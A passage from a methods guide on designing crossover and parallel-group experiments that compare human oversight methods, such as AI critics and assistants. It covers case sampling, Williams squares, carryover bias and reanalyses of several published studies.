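Researchers usually want to know how a method would perform with other overseers and on other cases. Both the people and the cases are therefore samples, and both add uncertainty. If the true benefit of B over A varies between cases with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the estimated benefit is roughly:

80 / (number of people) + τ² / (number of cases)

An analysis that treats the cases as fixed leaves out the second term. Its margin of error applies to new people judging the same cases. That might be what researchers want if they have a complete list of the cases that matter, but most oversight studies use a few dozen examples to represent future work.

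Suppose that 40 people each judge the same 100 cases, 50 with each method, and that τ is 15 points. That much variation is plausible, because a critic might help a lot with cases where it finds the fault and do harm where it misses it. The first term is 80/40 = 2 and the second is 225/100 = 2.25. Treating the cases as a sample rather than as fixed raises the standard error from 1.4 to 2.1 points and lowers the power to detect a 4-point difference from 80% to about 49%.

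With only 100 cases, even an unlimited number of people would leave the standard error at 1.5 points and the power at about 76%. Reaching 80% power would take something like 80 people and 220 cases, with each person still judging only 100 of them.

If everyone judges the same cases, and those cases happen to suit method B, everyone's results shift in the same direction. The problem is easy to miss because participants' scores may agree closely even if the comparison would come out differently on other cases. Drawing a fresh random set of cases for each person from a large pool makes much of this variation visible as differences between people. An analysis that treats both people and cases as random effects, meaning as samples from larger populations, is safer still.

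### How radiologists test reading aids

Radiology researchers face the same problem when they compare scanners or test software that marks possible tumours. Their standard design is the multi-reader, multi-case study. In the fully crossed version, every radiologist reads every case with every method, so differences in the radiologists' skill and the cases' difficulty cancel out of the comparison.

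The analysis treats both readers and cases as samples. One common approach recalculates each reader's accuracy, leaving out one case at a time, to measure how much the result depends on individual cases. It then combines this with the variation between readers to get a margin of error that allows for new readers and new cases. A study with hundreds of scans but only four or five radiologists can therefore have a wide margin of error.

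Because readers see each case more than once, researchers leave a gap, commonly about four weeks, before the second reading and vary which method comes first. The gap is meant to let readers forget particular images, but it doesn't erase skills, so it offers little protection if they have learned from the software where to look.

Four weeks may also be too short for some oversight work. A radiologist who sees hundreds of similar scans in a month may forget any one of them, but a reviewer could easily remember a strange security flaw or a vivid argument from a debate. Researchers who have plenty of cases with trusted answers can avoid this problem by rotating cases so that nobody sees one twice. The fully crossed design makes more sense when such cases are scarce, as they often are in medicine, where confirming a diagnosis can take a biopsy or years of follow-up.

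### A parallel-group trial of legal review

A recent trial shows how separate groups can work. When a person who is sued doesn't respond, the court can rule for the other side without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. Staff first have to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an AI assistant to help with this check in Los Angeles debt cases (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). It indicates whether each requirement is met and cites the relevant passages.

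The researchers gave 66 law students the same 80 minutes of training, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. The two groups worked in separate rooms and didn't know about the other condition, so contamination was unlikely. Each student reviewed 12 cases randomly assigned from a pool of 168, with up to ten minutes for each. Separate groups made sense here because a student who had seen which passages the assistant cited would have known where to look in later cases.

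Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time than those without it. Both kinds of error were lower with the assistant, so the gain in accuracy doesn't look like a threshold shift. From the published error rates, the assisted group caught about 75 of 89 defects and raised about 76 false alarms, while the unaided group caught about 67 and raised about 143.

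Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure here because defects were rare. Someone who approved every requirement unread would have been right about 94% of the time, as often as the assisted students and more often than the unaided ones (88%).

Worledge and colleagues compared the two groups' results on the same cases, which removes differences in case difficulty. But they describe no adjustment for differences between students. Their analysis accounts for the cases but treats reviews by the same student as if they came from different people, which is the reverse of the usual mistake. A few especially careful students in one group could make the result look more certain than it is.

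The size of the error depends on how much the students differed. The analysis covers 204 reviews per group, or about six per student. (If 66 students had each completed 12 cases, there would have been 792 reviews in total rather than 408, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) If lasting differences between students accounted for a tenth of the variance left after allowing for the case, the standard error would be about 23% larger, and the reported p-value for accuracy would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.002. If they accounted for three tenths, the p-value would be about 0.015. The gain in accuracy would therefore probably remain statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for these differences, but with a wider margin of error.

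The trial also measures only early use by newcomers. Court staff often have months of experience with hundreds of cases, and they spend about four minutes on each one. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether the benefit lasts once reviewers know both the job and the assistant well.

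## Latin squares and crossover schedules

A crossover needs a schedule that sets which method each overseer uses, when, and on which cases. A good schedule spreads practice and case difficulty evenly across the methods, so that the analysis can remove the effects of both.

### Two methods in two orders

With two methods, half the participants follow the sequence AB and the other half follow BA. The study of two interfaces for comparing robot clips, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, varied the order in this way. The usual model treats each score as a sum:

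score = person + period + method + noise

The person effect is how good someone is at the task in general. The period effect is how much everyone improves or worsens by the second period, and the method effect is what the researcher wants to measure.

Removing the person effect can change a trial's conclusion. Bland's *Cross-over trials* describes a trial in which 12 patients with angina recorded between 0 and 348 attacks each over four weeks. An analysis that treats the drug and placebo results as coming from different people finds no clear difference (p = 0.4). But 11 of the 12 patients had fewer attacks on the drug, and comparing each patient with themselves gives p = 0.006.

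Now suppose practice adds *g* points between the periods, and B is better than A by *d* points. People in the AB group get the practice gain and also move to the better method, so their scores change by *g* + *d*. People in the BA group get the same practice gain but move to the worse method, so their scores change by *g* − *d*. Subtracting one from the other removes *g*:

*d* = (average change in AB − average change in BA) / 2

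Half the sum of the two average changes gives *g*. Here are eight invented participants, with the percentage of cases each judged correctly:

| Person | Order | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | 62 | 74 | +12 |
| 2 | AB | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| 3 | AB | 76 | 88 | +12 |
| 4 | AB | 84 | 92 | +8 |
| 5 | BA | 66 | 70 | +4 |
| 6 | BA | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 7 | BA | 80 | 84 | +4 |
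| 8 | BA | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The AB group improved by 10 points on average and the BA group by 2. B's lead is therefore (10 − 2)/2 = 4 points, and the practice gain is (10 + 2)/2 = 6 points. If practice had added 10 points, the groups would have improved by 14 and 6, and B's lead would still have been 4.

To find out whether chance could explain the lead, researchers compare the changes in the two groups with an ordinary t-test for separate groups, as *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies* recommends. The standard error of *d* is:

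(*s* / 2) × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the changes within each order (2.3 points in the example), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two orders. This gives a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 6. (Real overseers would be much less consistent. With 50 cases per period, luck alone would make people's changes vary by 8 or 9 points.)

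A simpler analysis subtracts each person's score with A from their score with B and averages the eight differences. The average is again 4, but the confidence interval is −1.7 to 9.7. Practice raises the differences in one group and lowers them in the other, so its effect cancels out in the average but still makes the differences vary more, which widens the interval.

The simpler analysis also gives the wrong answer when the groups differ in size. If persons 7 and 8 had dropped out, it would put B's lead at 6 points, because most of the remaining people used B second. The half-difference would still be 4, because it gives the two orders equal weight however many people are in each. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* defines the standard estimate the same way.

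Adjusting for practice doesn't always change much. Bland analysed a trial in which 86 volunteers took an accuracy test twice, once after a homeopathic remedy and once after a placebo. Their scores rose by about 1.9 points from the first period to the second. The estimated difference between the treatments was 1.1 points with the adjustment and 1.0 without it, and neither was statistically significant. Bland recommends adjusting anyway, since the practice effect could have been larger and there is nothing to lose.

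The model assumes that practice adds the same number of points whichever method people use, and the same trial shows how this assumption can fail. Many volunteers reached the test's maximum score of 108, so they had no room to improve. In an oversight study, if a method takes people close to 100% in the first period, practice can add little in the second. Researchers should choose cases hard enough that even practised people using the better method still make mistakes.

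### A plain Latin square for four methods

Three methods can come in six orders, four in 24 and five in 120. Few oversight studies have enough participants to use 120 orders, so researchers choose a small set that is still fair. In a Latin square, every method appears once in each sequence and once in each position. The easiest way to make one is to write down the methods and keep moving the first one to the end, as in this example from Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*:

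| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

Each method is used equally often by fresh newcomers and by practised, tired people. But B comes straight after A in three of the four sequences and first in the other. If A is an AI critic that teaches reviewers where to look, and this adds 4 points to their score with the next method, B's average will rise by 3 points and no other method will benefit.

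Rotated squares are easy to use by accident. *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research* (Richardson, 2018) looked at five papers from 2016 that used Latin squares to order their conditions. None explained how the researchers chose the square, and one team, when asked, said it had rotated the conditions.

### Building a Williams square

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to build squares in which every method directly follows every other equally often. For an even number of methods, the recipe is:

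1. Number the methods from zero, so that A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3.
2. Write the first sequence by starting at 0 and then alternating between the lowest and highest numbers left. With four methods this gives 0, 1, 3, 2, or A B D C. With six it gives 0, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, or A B F C E D.
3. Add 1 to every number to get the next sequence, going back to 0 after the highest number. Repeat until there are as many sequences as methods.

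| Sequence | In numbers | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3, 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | 1, 2, 0, 3 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | 3, 0, 2, 1 | D | A | C | B |

Each method now follows every other method exactly once. If A, B, C and D are arranged in a circle, the first sequence goes forward by 1 step (A to B), then 2 (B to D), then 3 (D to C, passing A and B). Adding 1 to every number doesn't change these steps. So across the four sequences, each method is followed once by the method 1 step ahead, once by the method 2 steps ahead and once by the method 3 steps ahead.

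This can't work with three methods. Suppose the first sequence is ABC. The sequence that starts with B must be either BCA, which puts C right after B again, or BAC, which puts C last again. The recipe also fails for larger odd numbers. With five methods, for example, the steps round the circle would have to be 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. These add up to 10, exactly twice round the circle, so the sequence would end on the method it started with, but each method can appear only once.

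The solution for odd numbers is to use a second square in which every sequence runs backwards. Five methods then need ten sequences, the first being A B E C D and its reverse D C E B A. For three methods, the two squares together contain all six possible orders. (Richardson states that a single balanced square is impossible for every odd number. That is true of three, five and seven, but mathematicians have found one for nine.)

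The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* produces these schedules online, and Sailer's *williams* function produces them in the statistics program R.

Researchers should choose at random which method gets which letter, because shuffling the letters keeps a Williams square balanced. Swapping C and D throughout the table above, for example, gives the balanced square that Penn State uses. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), which uses Williams squares to order the items it gives to AI judges, draws new random labels for each copy of the square. R. A. Fisher, who brought Latin squares into modern experimental design, wanted researchers to pick the whole square at random, but this usually destroys the balance of a Williams square. Richardson cites a calculation that only 4 of the 120 possible orders of the last five columns keep a balanced six-method square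 balanced.

A Williams square removes only some of the effects of earlier methods on later scores. If using A adds 4 points to the next score, B, C and D each gain 1 point on average, so comparisons among those three are fair. But A never follows itself, so it gains nothing and looks 1 point worse than it should relative to them. One remedy is to repeat the last period, so that people assigned ABDC do ABDCC. Each method then follows itself as often as it follows each of the others, but the study is a quarter longer.

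### Pairing cases with methods

The schedule also has to rotate the cases, so that no method gets an easier set. With two methods and two sets, this takes four sequences. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) had each participant do one programming task with AI help and a different one without it, and randomly assigned people to the four combinations of method order and task order.

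With four methods, the researcher can divide the cases into four sets and use a second square to assign them. In this schedule, the letter is the method and the number is the set of cases:

| Person | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B2 | D4 | C3 |
| 2 | B4 | C1 | A3 | D2 |
| 3 | C3 | D4 | B2 | A1 |
| 4 | D2 | A3 | C1 | B4 |
| 5 | A2 | B3 | D1 | C4 |
| 6 | B1 | C2 | A4 | D3 |
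| 7 | C4 | D1 | B3 | A2 |
| 8 | D3 | A4 | C2 | B1 |

The letters are the Williams square, used twice. The numbers come from the same square, with 1 to 4 in place of A to D and the rows in a different order. Across all eight people, each method is paired with each set twice, and each set appears twice in each period. Each set also follows every other set equally often, which helps if a hard set leaves people discouraged. All eight people are needed, because the first four use method A only on sets 1 and 3.

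*Pairs of Latin Squares to Counterbalance Sequential Effects and Pairing of Conditions* gives procedures for building schedules with these properties. Zeelenberg and Pecher (2014), in *A method for simultaneously counterbalancing condition order and assignment of stimulus materials*, extend these procedures to balance the methods people used two or more periods earlier. This is worth doing when a method's effects could last for the rest of the study.

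The same idea works when the conditions are different tasks. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) asked people to solve some reasoning problems and grade answers to others. The researchers divided 60 problems into four groups of 15. For each of four subtasks, they gave each participant three problems from a different group, so nobody graded an answer to a problem they had already solved.

Leaving the sets of cases out of the analysis can greatly reduce its statistical power. In an invented example from Richardson, six people read and recall three passages of very different difficulty under three kinds of instruction. The effect of the instructions is not significant if the analysis ignores the passages (p = 0.26), but it is if the analysis accounts for them (p < 0.001).

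### Filling the schedule and analysing the results

The number of participants should be a multiple of the number of sequences. If a sample size calculation gives 40 people and the schedule has six sequences, the study should recruit 42. The case schedule above needs a multiple of eight.

Picking a sequence at random for each person rarely produces equal groups. With eight people and four sequences, each sequence would get exactly two people only about 4% of the time. A better method is to write each sequence on the same number of slips, shuffle the slips and hand them out. When people join over several weeks, researchers can do this in batches that each contain every sequence once, so that a study that stops early is still nearly balanced. Whoever enrols the participants should not know which sequence comes next, or they could steer stronger people towards a particular one.

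Dropouts can then spoil the balance. *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) used a Williams arrangement to test pointing with the eyes and the hands under eight combinations of conditions. It enrolled 81 people and kept 69 for the main analysis. Both numbers are odd, so the sequences can't have had equal numbers of people before or after the exclusions.

Researchers should replace each dropout with a new person who follows the same sequence and judges the same sets of cases. They should write the rules for excluding people before they see any scores. Replacement restores the number of people in each sequence, but it may change the mix of people. If one method is so tiring that a third of those who start with it leave, the replacements who finish will tend to have more stamina. Researchers should report how many people left each sequence and during which method, and their analysis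 should include the periods that those people completed.

With three or more methods, researchers use a computer to fit the same kind of model, with terms for person, period, method and set of cases, because there is no single half-difference to calculate. They usually treat the people as a random sample and add a term for sequence, which captures any overall difference between the groups that followed different orders. If the model instead estimates a separate effect for each person, those effects already include the effect of sequence, because each person follows only one sequence.

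Many researchers leave these terms out. Of the software engineering experiments that Frattini and colleagues reviewed, only 35.8% dealt properly with learning and tiredness in the analysis, and 38.8% with the order of the methods. All of these papers cited guidelines on the analysis, so the rest of the field may well do worse. Practice still adds noise in a crossover design, though some researchers argued that the design had already solved the problem. In the eight-person example, ignoring practice made the confidence interval almost three times as wide. *Crossover-Repeated Measures Designs* (Tippey, Ritchey and Ferris, 2015) describes a case from human-factors research in which the proper and improper analyses led to different conclusions.

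The schedule also limits what researchers can test. Jiang and Chinchilli (2026), in *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials*, developed models that handle several outcomes at once, such as accuracy, time and workload. Researchers can also use these models to test whether each person's results vary more under one treatment than another, but only if some participants use the same treatment in at least two periods, which never happens in a Latin square.

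### Twelve people who did the same task three times

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, tested three methods in all six possible orders with only 12 people. The study was about help with physical tasks, not oversight, but it shows what a very small crossover can establish. Participants made tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. They did each task three times, once with no help, once with paper instructions, and once with guidance from an AI agent through an augmented-reality headset.

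The researchers reported first attempts separately from later ones. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Attempt | No help | Paper | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 29% | 70% |
| After starting with the AI agent | 67% | 75% | – |
| After starting with paper | 50% | – | 80% |
| After starting with no help | – | 60% | 100% |

The first row is the most trustworthy because nobody had done the task before. It amounts to a small parallel-group trial, with four people starting with each method if each order had the same number of people. The AI agent's lead is large, but four people per group is very few, even if each did four tasks. The strongest result this comparison could give is that all four people who started with the agent did better than all four who started with no help. If the method made no difference, a split that complete, in either direction, would still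 happen about 3% of the time (2 of the 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four).

The advantage also depends on the measure. On first attempts, people made mistakes in 16% of steps with the AI agent and 18% with paper, a small difference. They also took longer with the agent, about 187 seconds compared with 144 with paper.

Even the three percentages in the first row don't fit four people doing four tasks each. That would make 16 first attempts per method, so each percentage would be a multiple of 6.25, and none is. They would fit 2 successes out of 10, 4 out of 14 and 7 out of 10, for example. Either the orders had unequal numbers of people or some attempts are missing from the analysis, and Bellos and colleagues don't explain which.

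With two people per order, a study can show almost nothing about the effects of the orders. When two orders are compared, both people in one would do better than both people in the other a third of the time by chance alone. A second person in each order is still useful, because with only one, a researcher couldn't tell the order's effect from that person's peculiarities. By contrast, the asthma trial that Jiang and Chinchilli reanalysed assigned 210 patients to the same six orders, an average of 35 in each.

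Bellos and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the AI agent taught people more than the other methods did. People who had started with it succeeded in 67% of later unaided attempts, compared with 50% for those who had started with paper. With so few people, one or two attempts could account for this difference. The bigger problem is that nobody did a task twice without help, as the dashes in the table show. Unaided success rose from 20% on first attempts to between 50% and 67% on later ones, but people might have improved just as much by making the same sandwich twice without help. Measuring what the agent taught them would require a group that never used it, as with the skilling effect described earlier.

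Repeating the same task also shrinks the differences between methods. The AI agent was 50 points ahead of no help on first attempts, but only about 32 points ahead on later attempts (a simple average of the figures in the table), because people already knew the steps. A single average over all three attempts would describe neither newcomers nor experienced people. Repetition makes sense for studying how fast people learn a fixed procedure, such as applying a tourniquet, but much less for studying oversight, because someone who has already judged a case may only need to remember the verdict.

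*Ptolemy* (2026) avoided this with the same number of people. It compared three interfaces for exploring data. Its 12 participants followed the same six orders, two people to each, but worked with a different dataset in each session, so nobody could do better in a later session just by remembering what they had found in the same data. Each dataset appeared four times in each position, and the researchers spread the datasets as evenly as they could over the interfaces. Two people per order is still too few to compare the orders.

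## When one method changes performance under the next

*Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Knox, Taylor and Stone, 2011) reports a pilot study comparing two ways for people to train an agent, the first such comparison the researchers knew of. Sixteen students in an introductory computer science course taught simulated agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and to drive an underpowered car up a hill. With demonstration, the student controlled the agent from the keyboard and the agent learned to imitate them. With feedback, the agent acted on its own while the student pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. Each student used both methods on each task, with a practice session before each.

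Agents learned more from demonstration on both tasks, but the order seemed to matter a lot. Feedback worked better when the student had already demonstrated the task. When demonstration came second, it did only slightly better on the car task and did worse on the pole task. When Knox and colleagues compared only the sessions in which each method came second, the two were almost equal.

The orders were also unbalanced by chance. A simulated coin toss chose each student's order, and feedback came first for 14 of the 16 students on the pole task and 9 of the 13 who finished the car task. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 about once in 240 sets of 16 tosses. On the pole task, this imbalance would have shifted the average comparison toward demonstration by three quarters of any ordinary practice gain. It also weakens the evidence about order, because only two students used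 feedback second on the pole task and only four on the car task.

Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests and said it would be naive to call either demonstration or feedback superior. They suspected that demonstration usually does better, but tentatively concluded that people need more preparation for giving feedback, because demonstrating is much like playing a video game, while rewarding and punishing an agent is unfamiliar. They also thought people learn a good strategy more easily by controlling the agent themselves. If so, demonstrating the task taught students what to reward. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, better-prepared people who used only feedback had come much closer to the results of demonstration. The researchers planned a larger study with balanced groups.

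Fatigue, like learning, can carry over from one method to the next. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave in a kitchen, such as how fast it should move. Participants watched videos and gave their preferences in three ways, in an order set by a Latin square. A questionnaire took about 4 minutes and open-ended comments about 6. Choosing between pairs of robot settings needed 153 comparisons for complete coverage, but the researchers stopped it after 30 minutes, when participants had finished about 41.

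On average, participants rated the comments as slightly more effortful and frustrating than the questionnaire. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who had come straight from the pairwise comparisons and was severely fatigued. The other participants, on average, rated the comments as less effortful and less frustrating than the questionnaire.

The explanation is plausible, but leaving out one person is a poor way to deal with the problem. If one person went straight from comparisons to comments, the Latin square must have given roughly three to seven of the ten people that order, and others may have been tired too. Some people also went from the comparisons to the questionnaire, which could have made the questionnaire seem harder. Removing only the person whose ratings hurt the researchers' own method favours that method. A long break after the comparisons would have been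 better.

### The bias from unequal carryover

The two-period model described earlier adds up the effects of person, period and method. To allow for carryover, a researcher can add a term to each person's second score, *c*(A) for people who used A first and *c*(B) for people who used B first. Suppose A is better than B by *a* points, and everyone gains *g* points from general practice. The average changes from the first period to the second are then:

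- AB group: *g* − *a* + *c*(A)
- BA group: *g* + *a* + *c*(B)

The usual estimate of A's advantage is half the difference between these changes:

estimate = *a* − [*c*(A) − *c*(B)] / 2

General practice cancels out, and so does carryover if it is equal after both methods. Otherwise the estimate is biased by minus half the difference in carryover.

Suppose new reviewers score 74% with method A and 70% with method B, so A's true advantage is 4 points. A is an AI critic that teaches reviewers what to look for, so using it first raises their later score with B by 6 points. Using B first raises their later score with A by 2 points, and practice has no other effect.

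| Order | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 74% (with A) | 76% (with B) |
| BA | 70% (with B) | 76% (with A) |

A averages 75% and B averages 73%, so the crossover estimate of A's advantage is 2 points, half its true size. The methods also look equal in the second period, much as they did in the 2011 pilot. If the critic taught people more, adding 12 points to their later scores with B, the estimate would be −1 and B would appear better.

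A crossover therefore makes a method look worse than it is if it teaches people something that lasts, and better than it is if it leaves them worse off. If an exhausting method lowers the next score by 6 points and the other method has no carryover, the exhausting one will look 3 points better than it is. A negative skilling effect similarly makes an aid look better than it is, because people who have just lost the aid lower the average for unaided work.

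### Why testing for carryover first fails

A researcher can estimate the difference in carryover by adding each person's two scores and comparing the groups' average totals. Each total covers both methods and both periods, so the effects of method and practice are the same in both groups. In the example, the totals average 150 in the AB group and 146 in the BA group, so the difference in carryover is 4.

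But this estimate is very imprecise, because adding the scores keeps the variation between strong and weak overseers that subtracting them largely removes. With the figures used earlier for sample sizes (a standard deviation of 10 points and a correlation of 0.6), the total has a variance of 2 × 100 × (1 + 0.6) = 320, four times that of the difference. With 20 people in each order, the standard error of the carryover estimate is:

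√[320 × (1/20 + 1/20)] = 5.7 points

The 40-person crossover is large enough to detect a 4-point difference between the methods, but it has only about an 11% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in carryover. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 630 people. Comparing the methods in separate groups would take only 196 and avoid carryover.

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure that relies on this weak test. The analyst first tests for carryover, often at a lenient 10% significance level. If the result is significant, they discard the second period and compare the groups on their first-period scores, which carryover can't have affected. Otherwise, they analyse the crossover as usual.

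The test usually fails to detect carryover when it is real. In the example, it fails 82% of the time, even at the 10% significance level, and the analyst then reports the biased estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval from this crossover would contain the true advantage only about 71% of the time, and the two-stage procedure raises that to about 73%.

When there is no carryover, the procedure produces extra false positives. Suppose A and B are equally good, but the people in the AB group happen to be more able. Their totals will be higher, so the carryover test may be positive. The analyst will then compare the first-period scores, when the AB group used A, and may conclude that A is better. Because the first-period score is part of the total, the same chance difference in ability affects both results (their correlation is 0.89 here). When the carryover test is positive by chance, the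 first-period comparison also finds a false difference about 40% of the time. Overall, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 8.5%.

The statistician Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure was flawed. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, found that researchers were still using it and used a simple simulation to show again why they should not.

### Why a null order test reassures little

Many researchers instead check whether people do better or worse as a study goes on. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. A different kind of AI help was available in each game. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on moves that players had drafted, and a delegate acted for a player. The 81 groups were spread over all six orders, with 13 to 15 groups in each.

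On average, groups achieved 55.6% of the possible gains from trade in their first game, 55.7% in their second and 61.1% in their third. None of these differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.068), and the researchers took this as a sign that balancing the order had worked. But a difference can be large without being significant. The rise in the third game was about two thirds of the study's main result, an 8.4-point advantage for groups with the delegate over earlier groups without AI. (That advantage was itself no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.)

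The comparison can be biased even if the average score truly stays the same from one period to the next. An order test measures practice, fatigue and the average carryover, but the bias depends on the difference between A's carryover and B's. Suppose that in the earlier example, using A first adds 2 points to the next score and using B first takes away 2. The AB group goes from 74% to 72%, and the BA group from 70% to 72%. The average is 72% in both periods, so an order test would have no effect to detect, however many people took part. But the crossover would estimate A's advantage at 2 points instead of 4.

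Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out this kind of carryover. Someone who starts with the delegate may learn bolder trades from it and make them by hand in later games. This would improve results with the advisor and the coach, so the delegate's true lead could be larger than it appeared. Testing for such effects would take more than 81 groups, and they recommend that future studies use separate groups.

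### The dispute over balanced designs

E. C. Poulton and P. R. Freeman warned psychologists about this problem in 1966. They called it asymmetrical transfer, meaning that switching from method A to method B helps or harms people by a different amount than switching from B to A.

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, turn this warning into a formal argument. They ask when a balanced crossover would find the same average effect as a study with separate groups, and show that it does so under three conditions:

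- Average carryover is the same in both directions.
- The first method has not changed people in other ways that affect their later scores, unless the analysis adjusts for those changes.
- Any change over time would be the same under both methods.

To show how badly the first condition can fail, they invent an opioid painkiller that works well but causes severe withdrawal. People who take it before the placebo suffer so much during the placebo period that researchers would conclude from the trial that the drug increases pain. The second condition could fail in an oversight study if a good AI critic inspired reviewers to read about security flaws in their spare time.

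Because researchers usually can't verify these conditions in advance, Ho and Min advise against using balanced crossovers to estimate average effects. They accept that researchers with few participants may sometimes have little choice. For those cases, they suggest comparing the estimated effects in the first and second periods, but warn that a match proves little. In a two-period crossover, this check is equivalent to the carryover test, because the first-period advantage minus the second-period advantage (4 − 0 in the example) always equals the difference between the groups' totals. It therefore has the same 11% power.

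Vegas, Apa and Juristo (2016) defend the design in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments: Benefits and Perils*, which contains the guidelines Frattini and colleagues later used to judge 67 experiments. Vegas and colleagues argue that carryover is no worse than other threats to validity if researchers deal with it properly. They want researchers to consider before the experiment whether carryover is likely. If it is, researchers can use separate groups, choose a design that can estimate carryover, or report it as a limitation. They also recommend repeating the experiment with a different design, since a real effect should appear in both.

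Vegas and colleagues cite an analysis of 324 two-period crossover trials that tested for carryover at the 10% level. About 32 trials would be expected to test positive by chance alone, and 37 did on one outcome and 34 on another, so detectable carryover seems to have been rare in those trials. This is weak support for crossovers in oversight research because what people learn doesn't wear off as a drug does. Vegas and colleagues themselves give the example of programmers who learn to write tests before code and may keep thinking about tests when asked to work the old way.

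Their own experiment shows how hard their advice is to follow. Twenty-two students used two techniques for designing software tests, which found 55% and 47% of the faults. The researchers doubted that such different techniques would affect each other, but said they had to analyse carryover rather than rely on opinion. But if the students were split evenly between the two orders and each student's two scores were unrelated, an experiment of this size could reliably detect only a carryover difference of more than 30 percentage points. Any positive correlation between the scores would make the test weaker. A design with only two orders also can't distinguish carryover from an existing difference between the groups.

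Their advice on what to do after a significant carryover test is also inconsistent. They recommend keeping all the data, but in their summary they let researchers choose between all the data and the first period alone. A researcher who chose the first period because of the test would be following Grizzle's procedure.

The dispute is partly about how much bias to accept in return for less noise. Suppose the difference in carryover is 4 points, as in the example, which gives the crossover a bias of 2 points. The table shows the typical error of each design's estimate (the square root of the average squared error).

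| Total number of people | Crossover | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 80 | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |

With fewer than 80 people, the crossover usually gives a more accurate estimate despite its bias. Above 80, separate groups do better because a larger study reduces noise but not bias. This supports Vegas and colleagues on small studies, but the crossover's confidence interval will be too narrow, so readers can't see its bias as they can see the uncertainty in a small study with separate groups.

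Ho and Min have the stronger case when one of the methods is likely to teach people something, as an AI critic or a debate might. A crossover is easier to defend for two layouts of the same rating form, which probably cause little carryover. A researcher who expects carryover but can't guess its size should at least report how the conclusion would change if the two methods' carryover differed by, say, 2, 4 or 8 points. In the example, the corrected estimate would be 3, 4 or 6 instead of 2 if A had the larger carryover, and 1, 0 or −2 if B did.

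### Which remedies work

Rest is the simplest remedy and suits fatigue. The participant in the robot study might have given quite different ratings the next day. But researchers rarely try it. Frattini and colleagues found a washout period in only three of their 67 experiments: one of 30 minutes, one of a day, and one of unstated length. Rest also does little to undo what a reviewer has learned from a critic.

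Training everyone in both methods beforehand addresses learning more directly. If participants already know what each method can teach them, using one during the study will add little to their score with the other. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend intensive training for experiments of this kind, and tracking participants' improvement as they practise before the formal test. If the students in the 2011 pilot had driven the car themselves before the study, they might have given equally good feedback whichever method they used first.

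This remedy changes what the study estimates. If reviewers learn lasting lessons from an AI critic, training them all with it will improve their unaided work and shrink the critic's measured advantage. The smaller figure is correct for reviewers who have had that training, but it is a poor guide to how much the critic would help newcomers.

Analysing only the first period removes carryover completely, as long as the researcher decides on this before seeing any results. It also loses the statistical power of a crossover, so with 40 people the chance of detecting a 4-point difference falls to about 24%. A researcher who plans to rely on the first period should recruit as many people as for separate groups. The second period can then show what happens when people switch.

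The most informative remedy is to have some people repeat a method. Vegas and colleagues describe an experiment with four groups, AB, BA, AA and BB, the same groups as in the two-period stepped double wedge described earlier. Ho and Min propose a similar design, in which researchers choose each person's second method at random regardless of the first.

How well this works depends on the kind of carryover. The table extends the example to two cases. In the first, using A adds 6 points to the next score, whichever method comes next. In the second, what people learn from the critic helps them only after it is gone, because the critic points out the same faults anyway while it is present. In that case, people who repeat A gain only 2 points.

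| Group | First period | Second period, same carryover to both methods | Second period, lessons help only without the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| AB | 74% | 76% | 76% |
| BA | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| BB | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| A's average lead | 4 points | 4 points | 2 points |

In the first case, comparing A and B in the second period gives the right answer because the people using each method have the same mix of histories. Combining both periods, and adjusting each person's second score for their first, gives 80% power with about 80 people, which is twice as many as an ordinary crossover needs but far fewer than separate groups need.

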